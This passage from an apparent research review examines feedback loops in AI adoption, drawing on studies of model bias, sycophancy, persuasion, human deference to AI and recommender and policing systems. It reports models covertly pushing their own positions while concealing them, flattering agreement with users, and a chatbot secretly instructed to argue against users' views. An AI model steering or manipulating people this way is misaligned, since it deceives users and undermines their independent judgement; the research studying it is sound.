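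The researchers built 24 such dilemmas, in which protecting the climate conflicted with aims such as animal welfare, equality or consumer freedom. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six models produced 28,800 responses in total. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the models endorsed the plan 70 per cent of the time when it was already in place and 34 per cent when it was new. The models behaved similarly, and according to ScholarPeer, differences between them accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation.

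Some preference for existing arrangements is sensible, because change costs money and can go wrong. But a gap this large is hard to justify when the trade-off is the same.

The Waterloo researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating, and only tentative signs in advice on buying cars. Other studies have found related tendencies. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models dividing a safety budget between highways and cars were more likely to choose a split if the question described it as the current one. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models showed a stronger bias toward inaction in moral dilemmas than people did. The models' answers, unlike people's, also changed with the yes-or-no wording of the question.

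None of these results concern software purchases, so applying them to AI adoption is an inference. Suppose the Waterloo percentages applied to software for insurers, and that a model would endorse keeping any software it would endorse buying. Out of 100 insurers, 34 would get advice in favour of the software and 30 would get advice against it, whether or not they already had it. For the other 36, the advice would depend only on whether they already had it.

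Such a bias would slow the adoption of AI at first, then discourage people from dropping it. It could also give a temporary incentive a permanent effect. If a cheap trial led those 36 insurers to adopt software they had been advised not to buy, they would then be advised to keep it, even if its performance had not changed.

### Moving users towards the model's position

Advice on AI often involves questions with no clearly correct answer, such as how much human checking is enough. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions to find out whose opinion shaped the advice. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software engineering and how far to trust AI.

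The researchers first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's position. In a fresh conversation, a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. A second user leaned the other way. Two other language models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the tested model's position.

The average of the two scores measures how far the advice leans towards the model's position, whatever the user thinks. Half the difference between them measures how far the advice follows the user. Suppose the model's position is that the insurer should use software. If a manager who prefers software gets a reply scoring +3 and a manager who prefers clerks gets one scoring −1, the advice leans towards the model's position by 1 and follows the user by 2.

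On public policy, the models fell into three groups:

| Model | Influence of the model's position | Influence of the user's view | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

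*Results from Pradhan and colleagues for 50 public policy questions.*

Grok pushed its own position the hardest. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly went along with the user, while Claude and Muse usually reached no verdict. The models were most neutral on public policy and pushed their own positions hardest on moral dilemmas.

The models seldom revealed that they had a position. When the user disagreed with a model's position, 46 per cent of the replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when the user agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's view, 85 per cent presented no opinion as the model's own. A common test of even-handedness would have missed this, because all six models argued either side at nearly full strength when the researchers asked for the best argument for it.

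A model that tends to agree with the user could also contribute to the loop, even if it has no bias towards AI. Before the insurer automates, the person asking for advice might be a head of claims with doubts about software. Afterwards, it might be an automation manager who already wants more automation, and the model would strengthen that view. Link 1 could then arise because a different person is asking, and a test with neutral questions would find no bias.

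Twenty of the questions concerned how much authority AI should have, such as whether to trust an AI over a confident friend. The models favoured their own positions on these questions too. But the two influence measures capture the strength of a model's influence, not its direction, so a model with a strong influence could be steering users towards trusting AI less. For example, on a software engineering question about how a small team should approve code changes, Grok advised requiring a review of every change, whether or not the user wanted one. If the reviewers are people, that advice favours more human involvement.

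### Possible causes

#### Training text

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate AI with growth and innovation because so much of their training text does. Their evidence is consistent with this: eleven models from companies in several countries had the same bias, and changing a job title was enough to raise a salary estimate. But the companies also use similar training methods, so the agreement between models does not show that the text is the cause.

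There is better evidence that models copy attitudes from documents they are given. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers showed language models scientific papers about how people respond to possible losses. The models accepted 51 per cent more gambles after one paper than after another with different findings. Findings from fewer than 50 people had almost the same effect as findings from more than 10,000. The effect weakened but did not vanish when copying people's bias would lose money. An insurer that pastes a supplier's brochure into a chatbot might therefore get advice that reflects the brochure's enthusiastic tone more than the strength of its evidence.

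Trabelsi and colleagues also suggest a possible second feedback loop. If models write favourably about AI and later models train on that text, the enthusiasm could persist after public opinion has changed. They do not test this hypothesis.

#### Preference training

After learning from text, most models go through further training that rewards answers people like. Trabelsi and colleagues think this could add to the lean, because people may prefer answers that sound ambitious or agree with them. Their experiments do not compare the same model's advice about AI before and after this stage, which would be a good test.

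Pradhan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training affects the advice models give. All six of their models could argue either side, yet they gave very different advice, so differences in ability cannot explain the results. The researchers attribute the differences in advice to companies' training choices. They also found a pattern of internal activity in three models that indicated whether the model's position agreed with the user's. Changing that pattern reversed the advice in two of the three. This is good evidence that a model's position can affect its advice, but it does not show which stage of training produced the position.

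#### The assistant's identity

Companies usually tell their models that they are AI assistants, which might lead the models to favour AI in general. Of the three explanations, this one has the strongest causal evidence, because when Lehr and colleagues changed a model's assigned identity, its preference changed too. However, they showed this only for preferences between brands, and a model that prefers ChatGPT to Gemini may not prefer software to clerks.

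In Trabelsi and colleagues' first experiment, the instructions told the models how to format a list but did not mention that they were AI assistants. AI still appeared in three quarters of the lists, which suggests that models do not need to be assigned an AI identity to include it. They may have picked up that identity in training, however, so the result does not rule out identity as an explanation. Researchers could test this by repeating the salary experiment, telling some models that they are AI assistants and others that they are human economists.

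### Advice on adoption and regulation

None of these studies asked a model whether an organisation should adopt, extend or end its use of AI. Lehr and colleagues came closest with the hospital and the software firm, but the models rated AI products and had no human alternative to consider.

The evidence on regulation is even less direct. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a game with three roles: a user who decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer who decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce the rules. In some versions, the user earned 4 points from a safe product, 0.8 from an unsafe one and nothing from avoiding AI, so trusting it was always the better choice. GPT-4o still tended to avoid AI in these versions when the regulator lost many points by enforcing the rules.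 The models also played a stricter regulator when the reward for catching unsafe developers was larger.

A model's choices in a game may differ from the advice it would give a ministry. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that ranks AI first in a list of investments would also recommend weak rules for it. By contrast, Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey-based study in which language models expressed more positive attitudes than people do towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work).

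A direct test of adoption advice would have to separate pro-AI bias from status quo bias. Researchers could describe software and clerks that perform equally well and cost the same, and vary which of them the insurer already uses. The results might look like this:

| Option | Endorsed when new | Endorsed when already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 44% | 80% |
| Clerks | 34% | 70% |

*Invented figures.*

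In this example, the model favours software over clerks by 10 percentage points in each column, and it favours whatever is in place by 36 points in each row. Before adoption, the two biases oppose each other. Clerks in place get 70 per cent and new software gets 44, so the advice favours clerks by 26 points. After adoption, the biases add up, and the advice favours software by 46 points. Testing the model only on companies without AI would therefore make it look biased against AI, while testing it only on companies already using AI would greatly overstate its pro-AI bias.

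## Experiments on how people respond to AI advice and AI use

A language model that overrates AI affects the home insurer only if someone there acts on its advice. Experiments on this step, link 2 of the loop, have found effects ranging from no measurable change in a decision to a 21-point swing in support for a policy. Other experiments are relevant to link 3 because they measure what people want, how they judge, and what they can do without help after using AI.

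### Trusted advice that changed little

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered people a chance to win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some got no advice. The money was real, and the researchers told people which kind of adviser they had.

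People rated ChatGPT 0.98 standard deviations higher than human advisers for rationality and 0.92 higher for trustworthiness. On each measure, ChatGPT's average rating was higher than about 80 per cent of the ratings for humans. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and it affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for humans.

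Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the groups were small, so an effect of several pounds remains possible.

One likely reason is that ChatGPT and the human advisers made similar recommendations. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and people's averaged £35.90. ChatGPT had adapted to the person it was advising in conversation, but when the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

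This complicates the tests in the previous section, most of which questioned a model without including a user who already had an opinion. A model that strongly prefers software when asked directly might show little of that preference to a head of claims who has mentioned her doubts. The high ratings could still matter to the insurer, because people may return to an adviser they trust, but the donation experiment involved only one decision.

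### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether it pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

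The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They would have moved further apart if people had simply absorbed this imbalance, and 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that they would.

Decisions probably converged because even one-sided advice contains information. They converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts, and accuracy on questions with a right answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. People who expect a chatbot to agree with them can also discount its agreement. Consistent with this, decisions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. Decisions converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, but people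 still ended up no further apart than they would have been without a chat.

This counts against one worry from the previous section, that a model that goes along with its user would strengthen an automation manager's wish for more automation. But if the facts a model supplies overrate software, managers who favour clerks and managers who favour software could converge on using too much software. The 0.22 figure measures the gap between the two groups, so it would be the same wherever they converged.

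*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair personal conflicts and made them trust, prefer and depend on the AI more. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment compared sycophantic AI with AI instructed to be the opposite, so it does not show how people would have acted without AI.

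The two studies' results also seem to conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable, with weaker evidence that it made people less willing to use the chatbot again. Both results could be right if people like some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. In Oberman's model, an adviser that seeks approval gains from making people dependent, but users do not seem to approve of every increase in flattery.

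### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people who used it for three months. After the first four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to spend the next eight weeks arguing against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot for those eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

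Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was 21 percentage points after the open conversation and 1 point after the covert argument, which on its own could be due to chance.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who heard the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many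 persuasive conversations as those who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect growing over two months of contact with a familiar chatbot, although Oberman's model assumes that influence can build up from one message to the next. However, the surveys tracked opinion on only one policy, basic income, and people could come to rely on a chatbot more without changing their minds about that policy.

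Users in the covert persuasion group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.11 standard deviations lower. A company that slanted its model's advice towards its own products might lose customers in the same way, which would be a balancing loop.

A smaller experiment within the study is more relevant to advice about technology. In the third week, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60 per cent of the original effect.

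### Why the effects differ so much

| Setting | What the AI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a possible prize with a charity | Adapted to the user's plan | No clear change compared with no advice |
| Thirty kinds of economic decision | Mostly gave arguments for the user's leaning | Opposite groups moved 0.22 closer together |
| Eight weeks of everyday use | Briefly argued against the user's view when it could | 0.034 towards the AI's side |
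| A set conversation about social media | Presented the subject favourably | 0.168 towards the AI's side |
| A set conversation about basic income | Openly argued against the user's view | 0.36 towards the AI's side |

*Effects in standard deviations, from Maier and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Velez and colleagues. The 0.22 is a change in the gap between two groups, so it is not directly comparable with the figures below it.*

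These results are compatible. AI had a large effect when the conversation was about the subject and the AI pushed consistently in one direction. It had little effect when the subject hardly came up, or when the AI recommended roughly what another person would have. How much people trusted the adviser poorly predicted whether their decision would change.

A head of claims who asks an assistant whether to buy software raises the subject herself, which removes the main obstacle to covert persuasion. But an ordinary assistant has no instructions to change her mind. The social media conversation is probably the closest match of the five results, because it involved moderately slanted answers about a technology. If an AI adviser's bias had a similar effect, it would change some close decisions and leave most others unchanged.

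### Wrong advice and loss of trust

People often follow AI advice that is wrong or biased. In hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), participants who worked with a moderately biased system matched its racial preferences almost exactly.

The AI label itself can increase influence. In one experiment by Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw another answer and could change their own. When the other answer disagreed with theirs, they switched as follows:

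| Real source of the answer | What people thought the source was | Switched after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% |
| Person | AI | 32% |
| AI | Person | 17% |
| Person | Person | 11% |

*Results from Glickman and Sharot.*

People switched answers almost as often when shown a human answer labeled as AI as when shown a real AI answer. In this task, at least, believing that an answer came from an AI mattered more than its actual source. An insurer's staff might therefore defer too much to a simple set of rules if its supplier describes it as AI.

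The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If using AI makes people like it more, they could catch fewer of its errors and so see fewer reasons to stop using it. This would be a reinforcing loop, but no experiment described here follows the same people through all of these steps.

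Seeing an AI make mistakes has the opposite effect and lowers people's trust in it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, after a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose subtitle states its finding, "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites that paper. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites more recent studies in which people followed an AI less if it failed at the start. These results fit the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, in which a model that had been consistently wrong became much less persuasive, but only when people learned the right answers.

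Loss of trust after errors is a balancing loop, but it works only if people notice the errors. It can also overcorrect. "Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err" reports that people abandoned an algorithm that would still have done better than they did. An insurer might drop good software after one mistake, or keep poor software for years because nobody checks the claims it rejects.

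Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning could replace direct experience of errors. Participants classified images of tissue as showing or not showing an invented disease, with advice from an AI that was systematically wrong about some of the images. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias than those told that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced how much bias participants picked up.

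In the last of the three experiments, however, people who used the AI made more errors than people who worked without it, even though the warning gave some protection. The images were easy to classify and the AI's mistakes were noticeable, so participants could have ignored its bad advice. The insurer could apply the first result at almost no cost by showing its software's error rate instead of its accuracy, if it knows that rate.

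### Judgement after repeated use

AI can also change the answers people give before they see its advice on a question. In the experiment on faces, a first group judged 53 per cent of the sets to be more sad, although exactly half were. Glickman and Sharot trained image-recognition software on those answers, and it classified 65 per cent of the sets as more sad. A second group then judged each set before seeing the software's answer. Over 300 sets, the share they judged to be more sad rose from 51 per cent in the first block to 61 per cent in the last. There was no such rise among people who saw other people's answers instead.

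The bias grew from about 3 percentage points in the first group to an average of about 6 in the second, a loop gain of roughly 2. Few experimental results allow this calculation, but this one measures growth in an error in judging faces, not in AI adoption. It also covers only one pass through the loop, because the researchers did not train new software on the second group's answers to see whether the bias kept growing.

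The amplification depended on poor data. When Glickman and Sharot trained the software on correct answers with a tilt of 3 points, it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every set more sad. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

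Later studies support parts of this result but do not repeat the original experiment. Vicente and Matute had people classify 60 images with AI advice and then 25 without it, to test whether the AI's bias carried over to the unaided images. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits for strangers from photographs. AI suggestions that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Suggestions that contradicted stereotypes reversed the bias, though people were less likely to follow them. Because people could see the suggestions while choosing, the experiments are stronger evidence that people follow AI than that it changes how they judge on their own.

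Learned bias could distort an organisation's checks on its software. Suppose the insurer's software rates claims for burst pipes as more suspicious than they are, and the remaining clerks learn to do the same from working with it. If the insurer then checked the software against the clerks' judgments, the two would agree closely and the software would look more accurate than it is. Clerks who had never used it would provide a better comparison.

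### Whether using AI makes people choose it again

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, which meant many people did not get the partner they had chosen. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

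The effect was significant both among people who had wanted AI and among those who had wanted a human. Those who had wanted a human changed their beliefs about what AI could do, although they did not find the AI more empathetic or enjoyable than others found their human partners. Among everyone who talked to an AI, ratings of its emotional support rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. People can therefore become more willing to use AI after being given it against their wishes, which is relevant to employees whose company requires them to use it.

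The paper's counts suggest that the gap of almost 25 points came more from the human conversations than from the AI ones. Among people who talked to an AI, the share choosing AI rose by only about 2 points, from about 68 per cent. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5. The comparison is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the later one "a human stranger", but it suggests that contact with people can weaken a preference for AI. If the same is true at work, an insurer that has clerks handle some claims would also keep its managers familiar with the alternative to AI.

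To see whether preferences shift over a longer period, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI to talk about personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5. People could choose both. Each change was small, at 0.12 standard deviations, and depended on what people had talked about:

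| Assigned topic | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

*Preferences for talking about personal issues, from Shi and colleagues.*

Everyone in the study used AI, so the overall rise could partly reflect a wider trend, but that would not explain the differences between topics, because the researchers assigned the topics at random. The analysis covers only 39 per cent of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who dropped out may have liked AI less. The groups also started from different levels, which the researchers adjusted for. People reported what they would choose, and nobody recorded whom they turned to afterwards.

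In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that such choices are path-dependent because people get used to AI being always available and consistent, which makes turning to a busy or distracted friend seem harder than before. They compare the process to friendships at work, where colleagues start by sharing a task and later confide in each other. An employee who gets used to instant answers might likewise find it harder to wait for an expert colleague.

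There is much less evidence from work tasks. In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people spent two days using an AI system to organise a series of university talks, with simulated speakers answering their emails. The participants became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the system more, though they still wanted control in unusual cases. The system was also learning their preferences from their corrections, so part of the extra reliance may have been a sensible response to better performance. The randomised study of scientific papers described earlier was far larger and took place in people's real work, and it found only a small rise in later AI use.

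### Performance and persistence without AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report experiments with 1,222 people, in which those who used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes did worse once they no longer had it. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with access to an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

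People who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, or about half a problem out of three. The AI group also skipped more problems (20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent). Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up, because it brought no reward and wrong answers brought no penalty.

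In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the differences shrank. On average, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the three final problems and the other group 77 per cent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. The second estimate is more trustworthy and suggests a real but small loss of performance. A third experiment tested reading comprehension.

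In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not show cause and effect. Those who had access to it but reported never using it solved 89 per cent, although they had worked under almost the same conditions as the group without AI, which solved 77 per cent. People who made different choices about using the assistant must therefore also have differed in ability or motivation.

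The results fit the part of Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill in which people who delegate miss out on practice. They provide little evidence that unused skill decays, the other part of the model, because the group without AI had just spent several minutes practising fractions and the AI group had lost a tool without warning. The participants were also relearning school mathematics for a few dollars, so the results may not apply to experienced workers such as claims clerks. Liu and colleagues cite two trials with students that come closer to showing a lasting effect. In one, GPT-4 reduced later unaided performance in mathematics, though a version that guided students towards the answer did less harm. In the other, undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework.

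If the effect on persistence holds up, people who get less practice because they use AI could come to use it more. Someone who gives up sooner without AI has a reason to ask for it sooner next time, even if their skill has not changed. The experiments ended before participants could choose whether to ask for AI again.

### Advice about AI and decisions by committees

Most of these experiments concerned subjects other than AI. Conlon and Schwardmann describe one exception, a study by Sun and Wang of attitudes towards self-driving cars. A chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them increased their trust in AI but left their attitudes to the cars largely unchanged. If that pattern also holds in companies, a conversation about AI could make a manager more willing to rely on AI advice without immediately persuading her to buy anything. A fuller test of link 2 would have managers ask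 an AI whether to use AI for a real task, and randomly vary how strongly its advice favoured AI.

The participants were also individuals, mostly doing short or personal tasks. In a company, several people may have to approve a purchase, and a vote can enlarge or shrink the effect of advice. Suppose five directors decide independently whether to buy claims software, and each is equally likely to vote for or against it. If all five have a conversation that raises their chance of voting yes by 21 points, the chance of a majority in favour rises from 50 to 85 per cent. If only one director has the conversation, it rises to about 58 per cent. If all five have the conversation but it shifts each of them by 1 point, as in the covert experiment, the chance of a majority in favour rises to about 52 per cent.

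Real directors decide together. Their discussion might expose a weak argument, or they might defer to the one colleague who arrives with a polished AI-written case. They may also take months to decide, and by then the effect of a single conversation could have faded. A committee that consults the same model at every stage would renew the effect, and one that writes the model into its purchasing rules would extend it to people who weren't part of the conversation.

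## Records from systems in use

Most of the experiments in the previous section lasted minutes or weeks. Software that people use for years leaves longer records, which researchers have used to study loops in shopping, policing, chatbot use and programming. These records mainly concern link 2, in which people follow AI advice, and link 4, in which AI is used in more decisions. None shows an organisation asking an AI system whether to use more AI.

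### Recommender systems

Recommender systems learn from choices that their own suggestions have influenced. Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo note in *The urban impact of AI* (2026) that only the companies that run such systems can currently observe the whole feedback loop. Outside researchers therefore usually simulate it.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, did this with the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They prepared each recommender on six months of real data, then simulated the next two years in monthly rounds:

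1. Choose. Each day, a simulated user picks as many items as the real user did that day. The adoption rate is the chance that a pick comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the user picks from a mixture of popular items, past favourites and unfamiliar items.
2. Retrain. At the end of the month, the recommender learns from the simulated choices.
3. Recommend. The retrained recommender produces new lists.
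4. Repeat. The next month begins with those lists.

The researchers tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. In the Amazon data, higher adoption generally concentrated sales on fewer products. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. The coefficient rose most with one recommender, from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Coffee, the most popular product, sold 36 per cent more at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. Concentration changed much less in the Last.fm data.

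The results for individual variety depend on whether users are compared with each other or with their earlier selves. After two years, simulated Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly than those with lower rates, which suggests that recommendations broaden people's tastes. But variety fell over the two years at every adoption rate, which suggests that the loop narrows them. Barlacchi and colleagues favour the second interpretation, but the recommender cannot be the only cause, because variety fell even at zero adoption. The simulated users chose partly from their own past favourites and from already popular items, so they could get stuck in habits without a recommender.

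The design of a recommender can also affect whether a loop between people and software concentrates choices or spreads them out. Mauro and colleagues ran a similar simulation of 1,083 people choosing places to visit in New York. At full adoption, one recommender made visits about 47 per cent more unequal across venues, by the Gini coefficient, and another made them about 7 per cent less unequal.

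In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same two years with a different adoption rate, which no real company can do. But the simulated users follow rules the researchers wrote, and real people may behave differently. The Amazon data also come from 2018 to 2020, when the site was already recommending products, so even the zero-adoption runs started from choices that recommendations had influenced.

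The researchers fixed the adoption rate in each run, which is the most important limit for the question of AI adoption. Their simulations can show how a given level of reliance changes what people choose, but not whether reliance grows.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers then add the crimes they find there to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as drawing balls from an urn, much like David's account of path dependence. Each recorded incident is a ball in its district's colour. The officer goes to the district whose colour is drawn, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added.

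Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a one in ten chance of finding some. For historical reasons, the records contain 60 incidents in A and 40 in B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents already on record | 60 | 40 |
| Next 1,000 patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Incidents found | 60 | 40 |
| New total | 120 | 80 |
| Incidents kept under the correction | 24 | 24 |
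| New total with the correction | 84 | 64 |

*Invented figures, ignoring chance variation.*

Without the correction, district A still has 60 per cent of the records after 1,000 patrols. The new data seem to confirm the old, but they only reflect where the officers went. Chance can shift district A's share, but with these starting records it will usually settle between 50 and 70 per cent, and more patrols will not reliably bring it to 50.

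The correction discards some of the incidents that patrols find, and a larger share where there are more patrols. District A gets 60 per cent of the patrols, so the software discards 60 per cent of the 60 incidents found there and keeps 24. In district B it discards 40 per cent of the 40 incidents found, which also leaves 24. District A's share of the records falls to about 57 per cent and keeps falling towards 50.

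The uncorrected model does worse when crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols. With the correction, it would get about 52 per cent. This can take a very long time, though. If the districts start with equal records and the software never discards any, the first district's records would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before the second got 90 per cent of patrols.

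The process is much faster when districts differ more in crime and the model discards old records sooner. The researchers simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and removed 1 per cent of the records each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending essentially all patrols to the district with more drug use, although a share proportional to drug use would have been about 57 per cent.

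Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols in the same way. Including them reduced the error but did not remove it. The correction should therefore apply only to incidents that patrols discover. The correction also assumes that both patrols and residents' reports reflect true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail otherwise. The home insurer could face a similar problem if software chose which claims to investigate for fraud, because staff would find fraud only among the claims the software chose.

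Adoption of the software itself did not grow unchecked. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in two zones of Atlanta that tried PredPol, the best-known product, in 2013, and rose in the zones that did not. The police then extended it to the whole city. But The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) analysed PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 per cent were right.

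Some police departments cancelled their contracts for predictive policing software. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), reports that police in Milpitas, California, left one year into a three-year contract because of the software's "minimal benefit". Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said they learned nothing new from the software. Chicago discontinued a different system, which scored people on their risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. By then it covered more than 400,000 people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*. Butt (2026), in *Illusion of AI neutrality*, writes that Canadian police still use predictive policing tools without formal, transparent audits led by government.

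The Milpitas and Rio Rancho departments stopped using the software because it didn't seem worth having, and neither department cited a feedback loop. Stopping was probably easier for them because they still had officers who could plan patrols, whereas the insurer has lost most of its clerks.

### Chat logs

Chat logs record the words people use when they defer to AI. Besides the rated conversations discussed earlier, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and so had a stake in the results. Another, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

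The study looked for three kinds of risk:

- Distorted beliefs: the conversation could leave the user believing something false, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
- Distorted value judgements: the user lets Claude make moral judgements, such as whether they are a good person.
- Distorted actions: the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

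Claude models rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of these ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions against the user's own values in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

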